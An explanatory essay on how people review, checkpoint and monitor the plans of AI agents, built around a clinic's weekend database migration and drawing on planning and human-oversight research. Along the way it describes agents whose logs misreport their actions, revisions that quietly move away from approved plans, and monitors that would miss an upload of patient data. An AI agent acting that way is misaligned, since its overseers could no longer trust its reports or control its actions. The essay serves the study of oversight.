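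Tomašev and colleagues propose this but don't report an experiment on it. It suits converting start times, because a program can compare every time before and after. It would be harder to apply if the clinic also wanted the agent to summarize each doctor's note in one line. Dividing that job by patient or by year would make the tasks smaller, but a clinician would still have to read each note to see whether the summary left out something important.

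### "Less like a story and more like a tree"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, doubts that reviewing plans can provide much safety. Soares asked how anyone could know, before launching a very capable general AI system, that it would do something good. One answer is that people have read its plan and are so sure of it that the system's own aims no longer matter. Soares rejects this answer for both very detailed and very coarse plans.

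Soares gives an example of a detailed plan that consists of an enormous string of bits the system will send to its motors. Reviewers decode it and find instructions for making DNA that supposedly codes for a protein factory, which would build a factory for molecular machines. They have every detail, but they can't confirm that this is all the plan does.

The coarse plan is to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results and use them to design the machines. This is easy to read, but most of what the system will do depends on results that don't exist yet, which is why Soares calls a real plan "less like a story and more like a tree". To approve the plan, reviewers have to trust how the system will think about those results and what it considers good. Reading the plan adds little to that trust, which comes from their view of the system.

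A tree of every path a task could take soon becomes too large to write out. If a task has ten points at which any of three things could happen, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths through it. A reviewer who spent one minute on each path would need 41 days without a break. Adding detail to each path would make the review take even longer.

### How far limits and checks answer the objection

Reviewers don't always have to follow every path separately. Suppose that at each of the ten points, the agent must pass the same acceptance check before it continues, whichever of the three things happened. The branches then rejoin, and the reviewer has 3 × 10 = 30 cases to consider instead of 59,049. A limit such as "Never change anything in `clinic_old`" applies to every path, so reviewers don't have to list the paths to know that it covers them.

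A reviewer can ignore how the agent carries out a step only if the step's check covers everything that later steps depend on. The row count in the clinic's thirty-step plan doesn't, because it passes whether or not the agent has copied the cancelled and missed appointments.

A check also works only if someone can test the results before relying on them. The clinic can compare the converted appointments with the originals and reject them without much trouble. In Soares's example, people may be unable to tell what a new molecular machine does without building it, which may be the dangerous step.

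Setting limits requires someone to name the harm, or at least the permitted changes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) observes that people often can't anticipate unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. It proposes searching the record of the run afterwards, which is too late if the effect is permanent. A rule that allows writing only to `clinic_new` is stronger than a list of forbidden acts, because it also blocks changes nobody thought of. But it can't prevent harm from a change the clinic allowed. For example, it wouldn't protect the text-message reminders if the clinic allowed the agent to delete `clinic_old`.

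Some readers of Soares's argument replied that people could accept only the kinds of plan they can check. Another objected that people can be wrongly certain they would spot a bad plan. The experiment with everyday tasks gives some support to that objection, since most participants trusted flawed plans. A reviewer's sense of understanding a plan is therefore weak evidence that they can check it. Having a test that a bad result would fail is better evidence.

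Soares was writing about systems far more powerful than today's, able to design new technologies and perhaps gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, so the argument doesn't show that reviewing a database plan is pointless. Soares also considers gaining confidence by running a system on many similar tasks, but rejects this for such powerful systems because the decisive act has no safe equivalent to practise on. Ordinary work often has a safe equivalent. The clinic could have the agent convert a copy of the database first, and rely on the coarse step partly because that test went well. The test would reveal a faulty time conversion, but it would reveal the problem with the reminders only if someone had thought to include the reminder program.

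## Does planning far ahead help the agent do the task?

People can review a plan only if the agent writes one before it starts work. Asking for a plan has little downside if agents do just as well with one, but if they do better by deciding as they go, it causes some tasks to fail and also takes up the reviewer's time. Researchers have compared the two approaches since the early 1990s, and the results differ from task to task.

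### Four designs

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, describe the main designs in a simple notation. The user's request is *q*, the agent's actions are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and the results it observes are *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. The symbol π stands for the language model that makes the decisions. An agent that works one action at a time chooses each action in the light of everything that has happened so far:

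*aₜ* ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *aₜ*₋₁, *oₜ*₋₁).

The clinic's agent would list the tables in the old database, read the result, look at the columns of one table, and continue like this through the weekend. On Friday, a reviewer would have no steps to read. They could check the request, the accounts and tools the agent can use, and any limits on it. To review the steps themselves, they would have to approve each action as it came up.

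An agent that plans everything first chooses all its actions from the request alone:

(*a*₁, …, *aₙ*) ~ π(*q*).

A program then runs the steps without consulting the model again. The reviewer can read all thirty steps before any of them run, and has good reason to, because nobody will reconsider them later. If the export in step 11 fails, the agent can't respond.

A third design adds revision. The agent plans everything and starts work, but if step *k* fails, it writes a new plan for the rest:

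(*aₖ*₊₁, …) ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *aₖ*, *oₖ*).

An agent that revises a thirty-step plan after a failure has the same information at that point as an agent that works one action at a time, but it uses that information only after something fails. The reviewer still reads all thirty steps, and also needs to know what counts as a failure, because that determines when the agent can replace the steps they read.

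The fourth design plans only the next part of the task in detail. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez developed it for robots in *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now*. The robot makes a coarse plan, commits to it, and works out the first step in detail. It carries out that step before planning the next one in detail. The clinic's reviewer would see the four-line plan, with full details for the backup and none yet for the copying.

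Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez wanted to keep each plan short, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with length. Suppose each of the clinic's four coarse steps takes three actions, and the agent has three options for each action. A planner that considers the whole job at once has 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences to search. One that plans each coarse step separately has 4 × 3³ = 108, plus the work of finding the coarse plan. Short plans also reduce the robot's need to predict the distant effects of its actions. In a later report, *Integrated robot task and motion planning in the now*, they used the method for simulated kitchen tasks that took about 100 pick or place operations.

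The saving depends on being able to plan the parts separately, which isn't possible when an early choice interferes with a later step, as when the backup took up the space the records needed. A robot that puts a pan in the wrong place can usually move it again, so discovering the mistake late does little harm.

### When thinking takes time

Some of the earliest experiments on keeping to a plan used the Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by carrying tiles to holes. Holes and obstacles appear and disappear while the agent works or thinks. In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version to compare agents with different levels of commitment to their plans, and found that commitment was useful.

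Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a more complex world, with fuel to manage and several kinds of goal. Committed agents ignored new options that conflicted with their current plan, unless the options were important enough to trigger a preset exception. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the most cautious one stopped to think whenever it noticed a change. The study tested 14 levels of commitment in worlds that changed at 11 rates, with 51 runs of each combination.

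Bold agents tended to score higher. The difference between the boldest and the most cautious was modest but statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied a lot, and in some runs the agent could, by chance, complete every task. In the fastest, both agents scored very poorly.

As the world changed faster, the bold agent's advantage over the cautious one grew and then shrank. In a slow world, few new options appear and there is plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, the cautious agent loses more time to thinking. But the bold agent also misses more opportunities, and each one matters more when an agent can complete only a few tasks.

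The agents in this experiment differed in how often they reconsidered their plans, not in how far ahead they planned, so it doesn't show that long plans are better. Bold agents did better because the world kept changing while an agent was thinking. The clinic's agent loses little by thinking for ten seconds while the building is closed. But if reconsidering the plan means waiting three hours for the manager to answer a message, the clinic has the same problem as the agents in the Tileworld, because its situation can change during the wait.

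### Plans that count on good luck

An agent can also plan as if nothing will go wrong, and start again when something does. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a planner that did surprisingly well this way at problems where actions have uncertain results. It works in four steps:

1. Treat each possible result of an action as a separate action with a certain result. "Drive to the next town" becomes "drive and arrive safely" and "drive and get a flat tyre".
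2. Use a fast ordinary planner to find a sequence that reaches the goal. It can pick whichever results it likes.
3. Carry out the sequence.
4. If the situation is not the one the plan predicted, make a new plan from there.

An earlier version, which kept only the most likely result of each action, won an international planning competition in 2004. Yoon and colleagues ran the newer version on the 2006 competition's problems, though not as an official entry, and it had a higher success rate than the winner in eight of the nine problem groups.

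The method doesn't account for the chance of getting stuck. The table shows how often the method succeeded in 30 attempts at some of the 2004 problems, compared with the best of the other planners.

| Problem | Can a mistake be permanent? | FF-Replan | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a destination, with roadside assistance available | No | 30 | 30 |
| Drive to a destination, with spare tyres on one of two routes | Yes | 7 | 30 |
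| Move disks between pegs, with a risky shortcut | Yes | 11 | 17 |
| Stack blocks that may explode and destroy other blocks | Yes | 5 | 0 |

The two driving problems show this weakness best. In one, the driver can call for help, so a flat tyre only causes a delay and FF-Replan can plan again from the roadside. In the other, no help is available, and a flat tyre ends the trip unless a spare is at hand. The route with spares is the better choice, but FF-Replan does not favour it because it plans as if no tyre will go flat.

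Yoon and colleagues concede that their planner did well largely because most competition problems were not very hard in this respect. For example, the exploding blocks were much easier in 2006, and FF-Replan succeeded 52 percent of the time. Little and Thiebaux argued for testing planners on "probabilistically interesting" problems in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007), and later competitions moved towards such problems. Yoon and colleagues also tried simulating each possible next action many times before choosing one, which improved results on the exploding blocks.

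Like FF-Replan's plans, an AI agent's plan usually lists only the steps for when everything works. If the export fails, the clinic's agent can try again on Saturday afternoon, but it cannot recover the missing appointments after step 29. A reviewer may therefore have to ask what the agent will do if it finds on Sunday evening that the copy is incomplete.

Other planners use probabilities to decide how far ahead to look. One by Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter estimates how likely the agent is to need a new plan, and extends the current plan if the risk is too high. *Towards probabilistic plan management* (Hiatt and Simmons, 2007) describes a system that limits how far ahead it considers tasks when repairing a plan. The system also replans only when a conflict is likely to matter, and it spent far less time replanning in simulations. Both methods need reasonable estimates of what might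 go wrong, which an agent seeing a database for the first time may not have.

### Planning a whole set of queries

Otani and colleagues tested whether language models need to work one step at a time when they answer questions from databases and documents. They compared working step by step with planning everything first and replanning only after a failure. One example question was whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Answering it takes four tool calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare.

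The agent can plan all four calls without knowing who owns Instagram, because a later step can refer to "the output of step 3". The comparison comes next whichever company the owner is.

The researchers ran four models three times on about 3,000 questions. Four of the five datasets used structured databases. The fifth, HotpotQA, required searching Wikipedia, and they combined up to five of its questions into one task. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was when it planned everything first. A negative number means the model was more accurate when it worked one step at a time.

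| Dataset | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.4 | +3.8 |
| GrailQA | −0.1 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +15.4 |
| WebQSP | +2.2 | +1.2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| GraphQ | −0.5 | +0.2 | +2.6 | +17.2 |
| HotpotQA | −3.2 | +1.2 | −9.8 | +2.6 |

Planning everything first and working one step at a time differed by less than four points in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Working one step at a time used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as much input text, because the model had to reread the tool descriptions and the history before every step. Three of the four models wrote more text when they planned everything first, but the increase was small compared with the input text saved.

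Gemini-3-Flash's two large gains probably reflect a flaw in that model more than the value of planning. When it worked one step at a time, it often repeated a failed call word for word. It repeated a call on 36 percent of the GraphQ questions, but never when it planned everything first. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan pushes the model to try something different.

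Harder questions usually lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both designs, whether the questions needed a longer chain of dependent steps or more parallel branches. The researchers also made the tools harder to use, for example by returning only one search result instead of ten. This affected both designs about equally in most cases, although Gemini-3-Flash's performance again dropped more when it worked one step at a time.

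The agents could retry up to eight times after failures, so equal accuracy doesn't mean their first plans were right. A reviewer who approved a first plan might still find that the agent had replaced part of it. The tasks also suited planning ahead. The data didn't change while the agents worked, and the agents only looked things up, so a bad query did no damage.

Most importantly for a reviewer, these agents replanned only when a tool returned no valid result, and many mistakes produce results that look valid. If the clinic's agent copies only the booked and attended appointments, the database will report success, and the agent will carry on if it is waiting for an error message. Planning ahead and revising later is safe here only if the plan includes a check that can catch a wrong result, such as a count of all the appointments.

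### Changing the plan too often

In a game or an unfamiliar building, an agent has to find out where things are before it can plan in detail. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied this in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They also used a simulated network of points that the agent had to cross while seeing only the part nearby.

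Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, was first told to write a new plan at fixed intervals. In Crafter, its average reward was 0.343 without plans, 0.379 with a new plan every four steps and 0.349 with a new plan at every step. The gain from planning was small, and the model had to write far more text to get it: about 20 times as much with a plan every four steps as with no plans, and about 70 times as much with a plan at every step.

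Planning at every step seems to have made the agent indecisive. In the network task, agents that planned at every step returned to the point they had just left more often than any others. The Tileworld's cautious agent lost points because thinking took time, but Crafter and the network task paused while the model thought, so constant replanning can do harm even when it uses up no task time.

The best interval varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash crossed the network best with no plan or a single plan at the start, perhaps because the task was easy for it. A smaller Llama model got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned.

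The researchers then trained that smaller model to decide when to write a new plan. It learned first from examples and then by trial and error. It reached a reward of 0.387, compared with 0.298 for a version trained the same way without plans. Trial and error alone did not teach it to plan well. Without the examples, the model that could plan scored 0.210, lower than the 0.274 scored by the one that could not.

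Plans may have helped partly by serving as notes. The agent could see only its 16 most recent observations, but it could always see its latest plan. A model that could see the whole game might gain less from writing plans. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that researchers often confuse the number of steps a task needs with how much text a model can take in and how long a system keeps information.

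A language model judged that even the trained agent completed only 20 percent of its plans within 15 steps, and dropped another 41 percent for a good reason, such as meeting a monster. Paglieri and colleagues use the term "plan drift" for the way a plan becomes less useful as the situation changes. They argue that a detailed plan gives clearer guidance but goes out of date sooner than a general one. This is plausible, but they did not compare plans at different levels of detail.

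People could also write the plans. The trained agent never collected a diamond alone, but it did with a person guiding it. The person gave one to three sentences at a time, such as an instruction to go east and look for iron, and decided on the next part after seeing what the agent had found, rather than writing out the whole route at the start. It took about 20 attempts, which is acceptable in a game.

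Another of the experiments suggests that developers might have to ask for plans even when the agent doesn't need them. When the researchers penalised the agent during training for writing long plans, it planned less often and more briefly, but its score barely changed. A company that trained its agents only to finish tasks with little computation could end up with agents that work well but give reviewers little to read.

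### What decides the cost of a reviewable plan

A task's length doesn't by itself determine how long its plan should be. The clinic's thirty steps are harder to plan in advance than Otani and colleagues' four tool calls, mainly because of what the agent will learn along the way, and less because there are more steps.

Some results only fill in a blank in the plan. The agent doesn't know on Friday how many appointments it will copy, but the number doesn't change what it does next. A plan can cover many such steps without becoming less accurate, and the evidence from database questions suggests that writing it out does little or no harm to the agent's performance. Other results change which step comes next. If the agent finds a program that still reads from the old database, it has to update that program or postpone the deletion, and a blank in the original plan couldn't cover both options.

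The agent can sometimes find such facts before it commits to a plan. Otani and colleagues' agents had to plan from the question and a description of their tools, but an agent in plan mode can look at the data first. On Friday, the clinic's agent could run a single query to see every status in the appointments table, which would give it one less reason to depart from step 13.

The agent can learn other facts only by acting. A website may show its next form only after the agent submits the previous one, and a programmer can't be sure that a patch works until they have tested it. A fixed plan for this kind of work has to be based partly on guesses. That may be why DeepSeek-V4 did worse on WebArena when Oota and colleagues held it to a fixed plan. An agent that can revise its plan can avoid much of this loss, but the reviewer will then have approved less of what it does.

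The value of planning ahead also depends on how much changes between planning and acting. The clinic closes for the weekend partly so that its records won't change, which makes Sunday's steps almost as predictable as Saturday's. If it stayed open, the agent could still plan the backup in detail, but any row counts it wrote down on Friday would soon be wrong.

Irreversible mistakes are a reason to look ahead even when the rest of the task is uncertain. FF-Replan could recover from bad luck on a road with roadside assistance, but not on one without it. An agent that plans only its next subgoal might find on Sunday evening that it should have kept a second backup on Saturday. In that case, thinking about the deletion early helps the agent do the task and gives the reviewer something worth reading without extra planning.

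When a detailed plan doesn't last, most of the wasted effort is the reviewer's. Suppose the clinic's manager spends half an hour reviewing the thirty steps, and on Saturday morning the agent has to replace everything after step 15. The manager has spent about half that time on steps the agent won't carry out, and hasn't seen their replacements.

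## When should an agent come back for another review?

Each time an agent revises its plan, less of what the reviewer approved remains. Suppose the clinic's agent revises its thirty-step plan ten times over the weekend, replacing a random tenth of the steps each time. About 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) of the steps the manager approved will be left, though the manager may think they approved the whole job.

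The agent could instead submit several short plans. On Friday, the manager would review the steps up to the row count. On Saturday evening, they would see the counts and review the steps up to the test booking. The agent would submit the deletions for review only after the website had run on the new database. The manager would read about as many steps in total, but fewer of them would rest on guesses. However, the manager would have to be available three times, and the agent might sit idle while waiting for an answer.

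Each of these stops is a checkpoint, where the agent waits for a person's review before continuing. Too few checkpoints let mistakes spread, and too many take up the time the agent was supposed to save.

### What people do when they find a mistake

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines how often an agent should stop and ask a person to confirm its work so far. The researchers began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks: booking a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the others.

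Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let people take control at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look. Checking every step didn't solve the problem either, and one participant would rather have done the work themselves.

When people found a mistake, they usually went through the same cycle:

1. *Confirm.* They compared the result with what they had wanted.
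2. *Diagnose.* If it was wrong, they went back to the beginning and read through the steps until they found the first error.
3. *Correct.* They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. *Redo.* They waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

People reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of the 40 attempts and the correction stage in 33. In five attempts, they failed to identify an error. Three of these were in the cooking game, where people saw that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it later.

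The most common errors were mismatches between what the agent reported and what it had done. In one case, the agent logged a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. A reviewer who compared that log with the plan would have found nothing wrong, so a checkpoint should show the effects of the agent's actions as well as its account of them.

### A model of when to check

Zhou and colleagues modelled this cycle to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected time a person needs to get the whole task done correctly. In their model, the agent has a fixed number of steps and gets each one right with some probability. After its first error, every later step counts as wrong until someone corrects the error.

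Suppose the person has just confirmed step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step has the same probability of success *p* and the same time costs, the expected time to finish is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *p*^(*j* − *i*) *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) (1 − *p*) [*d*(*m* − *i*) + *f* + *w*(*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* and

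- *c* is the time it takes to confirm the work at a checkpoint
- *d* is the time it takes to inspect one step when looking for an error
- *f* is the time it takes to explain the correction
- *w* is the time the agent takes to redo one step
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* onwards if the remaining checkpoints are the best possible ones.

The person always spends *c* on the check. If all the steps were right, the person continues from step *j*. Otherwise, the sum covers each place where the first error could be. If that error is at step *m*, the person inspects *m* − *i* steps, explains the correction, waits for the agent to redo *j* − *m* + 1 steps, and continues from the last correct step. A program can solve this by working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check.

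The published model also lets the probabilities and times differ from step to step. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the researchers made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, and the model put more checkpoints there. When all steps were equally reliable, it put a checkpoint after nearly every step if *p* was 0.70 or lower, and only one at the end if *p* was 0.99.

### The experiment

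The researchers then tested the model with 48 people from a university community. They used a simulated agent so that its speed and mistakes would be the same for everyone. Each person did three kinds of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The agent made a mistake in each of these runs, and everyone did one extra run in which it made none.

| Task | Steps | Probability of success per step used in the model | Time saved with the model's checkpoints |
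|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 0.875 | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 0.91 | 7.5% |
| Cooking game | 16 | 0.93 | 15.6% |

On average, people finished 13.5 percent faster with the extra checkpoints, in 229 seconds instead of 265. Each check was also 38 percent quicker, because people only had to consider the most recent steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the extra checkpoints.

How much time extra checkpoints saved depended on when the mistake happened. They cut the total time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5 percent, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little work to redo.

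These results favour checkpoints partly because the agent made a mistake in six of every seven runs. Zhou and colleagues based its reliability on agents that are now well out of date, and under their model a better agent should be checked far less often. The experiment also measured only time, in tasks where the agent could redo anything it got wrong. People confirmed finished steps, whose results they could see, rather than judging a plan.

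The researchers compared the model with other ways of spacing the checks only in simulations, not in the experiment. They placed checkpoints at random and varied the average number of checks. The best of these random policies took only slightly longer than the model's checkpoints. For tasks made up of similar, reversible steps, the number of checks seems to matter more than exactly where they fall.

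### A rule of thumb for the interval

A simpler calculation gives a rough interval between checks. Suppose a person checks the agent's work every *T* minutes, each check takes *c* minutes, and the agent makes *r* errors per minute on average. Checking then takes *c*/*T* minutes per minute of work.

Errors cost time too, because the agent has to redo everything it did after making one. An error is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it spoils half of it, or *T*/2 minutes of work. At *r* errors per minute, that costs *rT*/2. The total cost per minute is

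*c*/*T* + *rT*/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *r*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/*r*).

If a check takes 2 minutes and the agent makes one error every 100 minutes, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 2 / 0.01) = 20 minutes. Checks and redone work then take 6 minutes each per hour of work, or 12 minutes in total. Checking every 10 or every 40 minutes would raise the total to 15 minutes, so the interval doesn't have to be exact. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors still needs half as many checks.

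The same reasoning gives roughly the same intervals as the full model for Zhou and colleagues' simulated image-editing task, where confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. Each error adds about 13 seconds times half the number of steps between checks, so the best interval is √(2 × 10 / (13 × (1 − *p*))) steps. That is about 2 steps at *p* = 0.70 and 12 steps at *p* = 0.99. The full model's interval is slightly shorter in the first case and slightly longer in the second.

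The rule of thumb leaves out several things, including the chance that a check misses an error. If each check has only a 50 percent chance of finding an error, the error spoils an average of one and a half intervals instead of half of one, and the best interval falls from 20 minutes to about 11.5. The formula therefore recommends more checks for a less attentive reviewer. But people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them and miss even more errors.

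It also treats every error as lost time, but deleted records can't be recovered if no other copy exists. The clinic's agent can delete a database in a few seconds, so a check every 20 minutes will probably come too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a checkpoint before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems.

The error rate is a guess at first, and Zhou and colleagues propose updating it as the agent works by counting successes and failures. If the clinic starts by assuming 9 successes and 1 failure, and the agent then gets 20 steps right, the estimated error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 30, and the best interval grows by a factor of about 1.7. But 20 successful exports are weak evidence that the agent will delete the right files.

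### Why small revisions are easier to review

When a plan fails, an agent can write a new one from scratch or repair the old one by changing only part of it. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared these approaches using planning software and found that repair kept more of the original plan (stability) and could also produce the new plan more efficiently.

Stability matters most when people have already put a lot of effort into checking the original, as Saetti and Scala (2025) point out in *Optimally stable plan repair*. They use the measure that Fox and colleagues introduced, which counts the actions that are in one plan but not the other:

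*D*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* \ *B*| + |*B* \ *A*|.

Here *A* \ *B* contains the actions the new plan dropped, and *B* \ *A* contains the ones it added. If an action appears several times in a plan, each occurrence counts separately.

In their example, an agent crosses a grid to fetch a key and finds a wall in its way. It could take a new six-move route that keeps only the last move of the original plan, dropping six actions and adding five, for a distance of 11. Or it could go around the wall and rejoin the old route, dropping three actions and adding four, for a distance of 7. The second plan is more stable but takes eight moves. An agent that values stability may therefore do some extra work to stay close to what people approved.

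The clinic's agent faces a similar choice if it finds appointments with the status "rescheduled". It can add this status to the copying rule in step 13 and the row count in step 15, which changes only two of the plan's 30 steps. A new plan built around a different copying tool might be slightly faster, but the manager would have to read the whole plan again.

But a revision can be unsafe even when the distance is small. Patrón and Birch (2009) point out in *Plan proximity* that this measure ignores the order of actions, so it treats "A, then B" and "B, then A" as the same plan. If the clinic's agent moved the deletion of the backup from the end of the plan to just before the website switch, the distance would be zero.

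Patrón and Birch propose a measure that accounts for the order of steps and the expected final state, but it would barely register the change. Twenty-nine of the thirty steps are still in the same order and the final state is the same, so the plans would be 98 percent similar if the two parts were weighted equally. Yet a reviewer would probably consider this the most important change of the weekend. Replacing "delete the export in `/backup`" with "delete everything in `/backup`" would likewise affect the score no more than renaming a temporary file.

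A useful comparison therefore has to consider what a change means. *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison* (Myers, 2006) presents software that does this using a description of which properties of tasks and objects matter in a given field. For the clinic, that description might include which copies of the records exist at each point. The comparison could then show that the website switch would now happen without a backup.

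### Showing a reviewer what changed

People who use agents also have trouble comparing plans. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen. Six people first tried an early version, in which they could inspect and edit the agent's plan, watch the agent work, and correct an error the researchers had introduced.

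The prototype marked the differences between an old plan and a new one, but this often didn't help. One person mistook the new plan for a list of additions to the old one. Another found some labels inaccurate and had trouble matching steps whose numbers had changed. A third couldn't tell how "Added" differed from "Changed", and wanted to alter a single step without accepting the entire new plan. Two found going through every step tiring or unhelpful, and one wanted a short summary of the changes while the other wanted a preview of the expected outcome.

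The finished system shows the current and proposed plans side by side, with a summary of the changes. It never rewrites completed steps, but the agent can propose changes to pending ones. A proposal may affect one step, a short sequence or the whole remaining plan, and the system favours the smallest change that fixes the problem.

Venkatesan and colleagues tested it on 38 computer tasks that an earlier agent had failed. Working alone, the agent failed or only partly succeeded on 26 of them. When a person stepped in about twice per task, it fully succeeded on 17 of those 26 and partly succeeded on 6. That person was the paper's first author, so these results show what an expert can achieve with the system. Some of the 26 might also have gone better on another attempt without help, since 12 of the original 38 did.

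Only three tasks still failed completely. In two of them, a mistake in the original plan had affected so many later steps that changing a few at a time was no longer enough. This is a reason for an early checkpoint, and it fits the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which checks saved the most time when the mistake came early.

A revision is also easier to judge if the agent explains it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) offers a set of criteria for scoring agents, which asks what triggered a change of plan, why the old plan was not good enough, and whether the new one fixes that specific problem. The clinic's agent could answer these questions in three lines:

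- *Found:* 310 appointments have the status "rescheduled", which the approved plan does not mention.
- *Changed:* step 13 will copy them, and step 15 will count them.
- *Unchanged:* the plan still leaves out cancelled and missed appointments, and still deletes the old database and the backup on Sunday.

The last line gives the manager another chance to notice the most serious problem in the original plan, a chance they would not get if the display showed only the changed words.

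### What should trigger a fresh approval?

*Elapsed time* is the simplest trigger, but it doesn't suit the way agents work very well. An export can run for two hours without the agent making a decision, while a deletion takes seconds. Time is more useful for deciding when an approval expires. If the agent postpones the deletion for a month, the manager should review it again even if the plan's wording hasn't changed, because other programs may have started using the old database.

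A failed assumption is a good reason for an agent to come back for review, because the approved plan may no longer fit. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) describes a planner that relies on a model of what the available equipment and services can do. When something fails during execution, the system proposes a correction to that model, and a person must approve it before the system makes a new plan, so the person can check the corrected model as well as the steps that follow from it.

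A person or a program has to detect that the assumption has failed. Venkatesan and colleagues' system flags a possible problem when the agent keeps repeating the same actions and the screen barely changes. It requires both signs because a repeated action may be a harmless retry and an unchanged screen may still be loading. This method catches a stuck agent but misses one that copies the wrong appointments without getting stuck.

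*A change of scope* means that the agent plans to use a system, account or type of data that the approval did not cover. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that an application's specification include a "behavioral envelope", a set of limits on what agents may do, which software then enforces. But like the limits on a coarse step, an envelope can't prevent harm from an action it allows, such as deleting the backup.

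An agent should come back for review before an action that is hard to undo, even if the plan hasn't changed, because by then the reviewer can see the results of the earlier steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. It also calls for explicit rules for deletions, payments, permission changes, messages to outsiders and password handling, though the rule need not be the same for each.

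Whether an action can be undone depends on what has happened before it. If the agent deletes the old database, it can still restore the old appointments table from the backup, and if it deletes the backup first, it can make another from the old database. Only the second deletion is irreversible, which is step 29 in the thirty-step plan. A rule that stops the agent at every step containing the word "delete" would stop it at both, without showing the manager which one matters more.

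A reviewer may also want to change the task while the agent is working. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes letting people revise the goal at any time without making the agent stop and wait. That helps when the reviewer remembers something after the work has started, but not when only the agent knows about a problem.

### Which revisions should the clinic's manager see?

The table applies these triggers to the clinic's weekend.

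| What happens | Should the agent wait for approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It creates the empty table before making the export | No | The order of these steps doesn't matter |
| The copying command fails, and another tool on the clinic's server can make the same copy | No | The result, the limits and the checks are the same |
| It finds "rescheduled" appointments and wants to copy them too | No, but it should report this at the next checkpoint | The agent can easily remove the extra rows |
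| The row counts don't match, and it wants to continue anyway | Yes | The approved plan made the match a condition for continuing |
| It finds that the reminder program reads from `clinic_old`, and wants to change that program's settings | Yes | The approval didn't cover the reminder program |
| It wants to postpone both deletions by a week | No, but it should tell the manager | The clinic loses nothing by keeping both copies a little longer |
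| It is about to delete the last copy of any records | Yes, even if the plan hasn't changed | Nobody can undo it |

Under these rules, the manager might hear from the agent two or three times in a weekend. The number of revisions matters less than what they affect. The agent could change its copying method ten times without asking, but would need approval for any change to the backup.

Minor revisions can still add up. If the agent changes one step at a time and compares each version only with the one before, every change looks small, even when little of the original plan is left. The agent should instead compare each new version with the last one the manager approved, so that ten replaced steps count as a distance of 20 rather than ten separate distances of 2.

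The plan should also cover what the agent should do if nobody answers. If the counts don't match at 2 a.m. on Sunday, the agent can look for the missing rows or draft the message to staff, since neither depends on the manager's decision. It should not treat silence as permission to switch the website. If the manager still hasn't replied by Monday, the clinic can open with its old database, as long as the agent hasn't changed it.

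## Can software check that the agent keeps to the approved plan?

The clinic's rules for when the agent must come back for review work only if someone notices that one applies. The agent may not notice, or may report a step as done when it went wrong, and the manager won't be watching on Saturday night. Software called a monitor can do part of this job by comparing the agent's actions or their effects with the plan while the agent works.

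### Four things a monitor can compare

What a monitor can detect depends on what the plan contains.

| The monitor compares | The plan must state | It would detect | It would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions with planned steps | Each action, specifically enough to match | The agent skips the test booking in step 27 | The missing appointments in step 13, because the agent did what the plan told it to |
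| Effects with expected effects | The result of each step and how to measure it | The new database has fewer appointments than the old one | An upload of patient data to an outside website, if the copy is correct |
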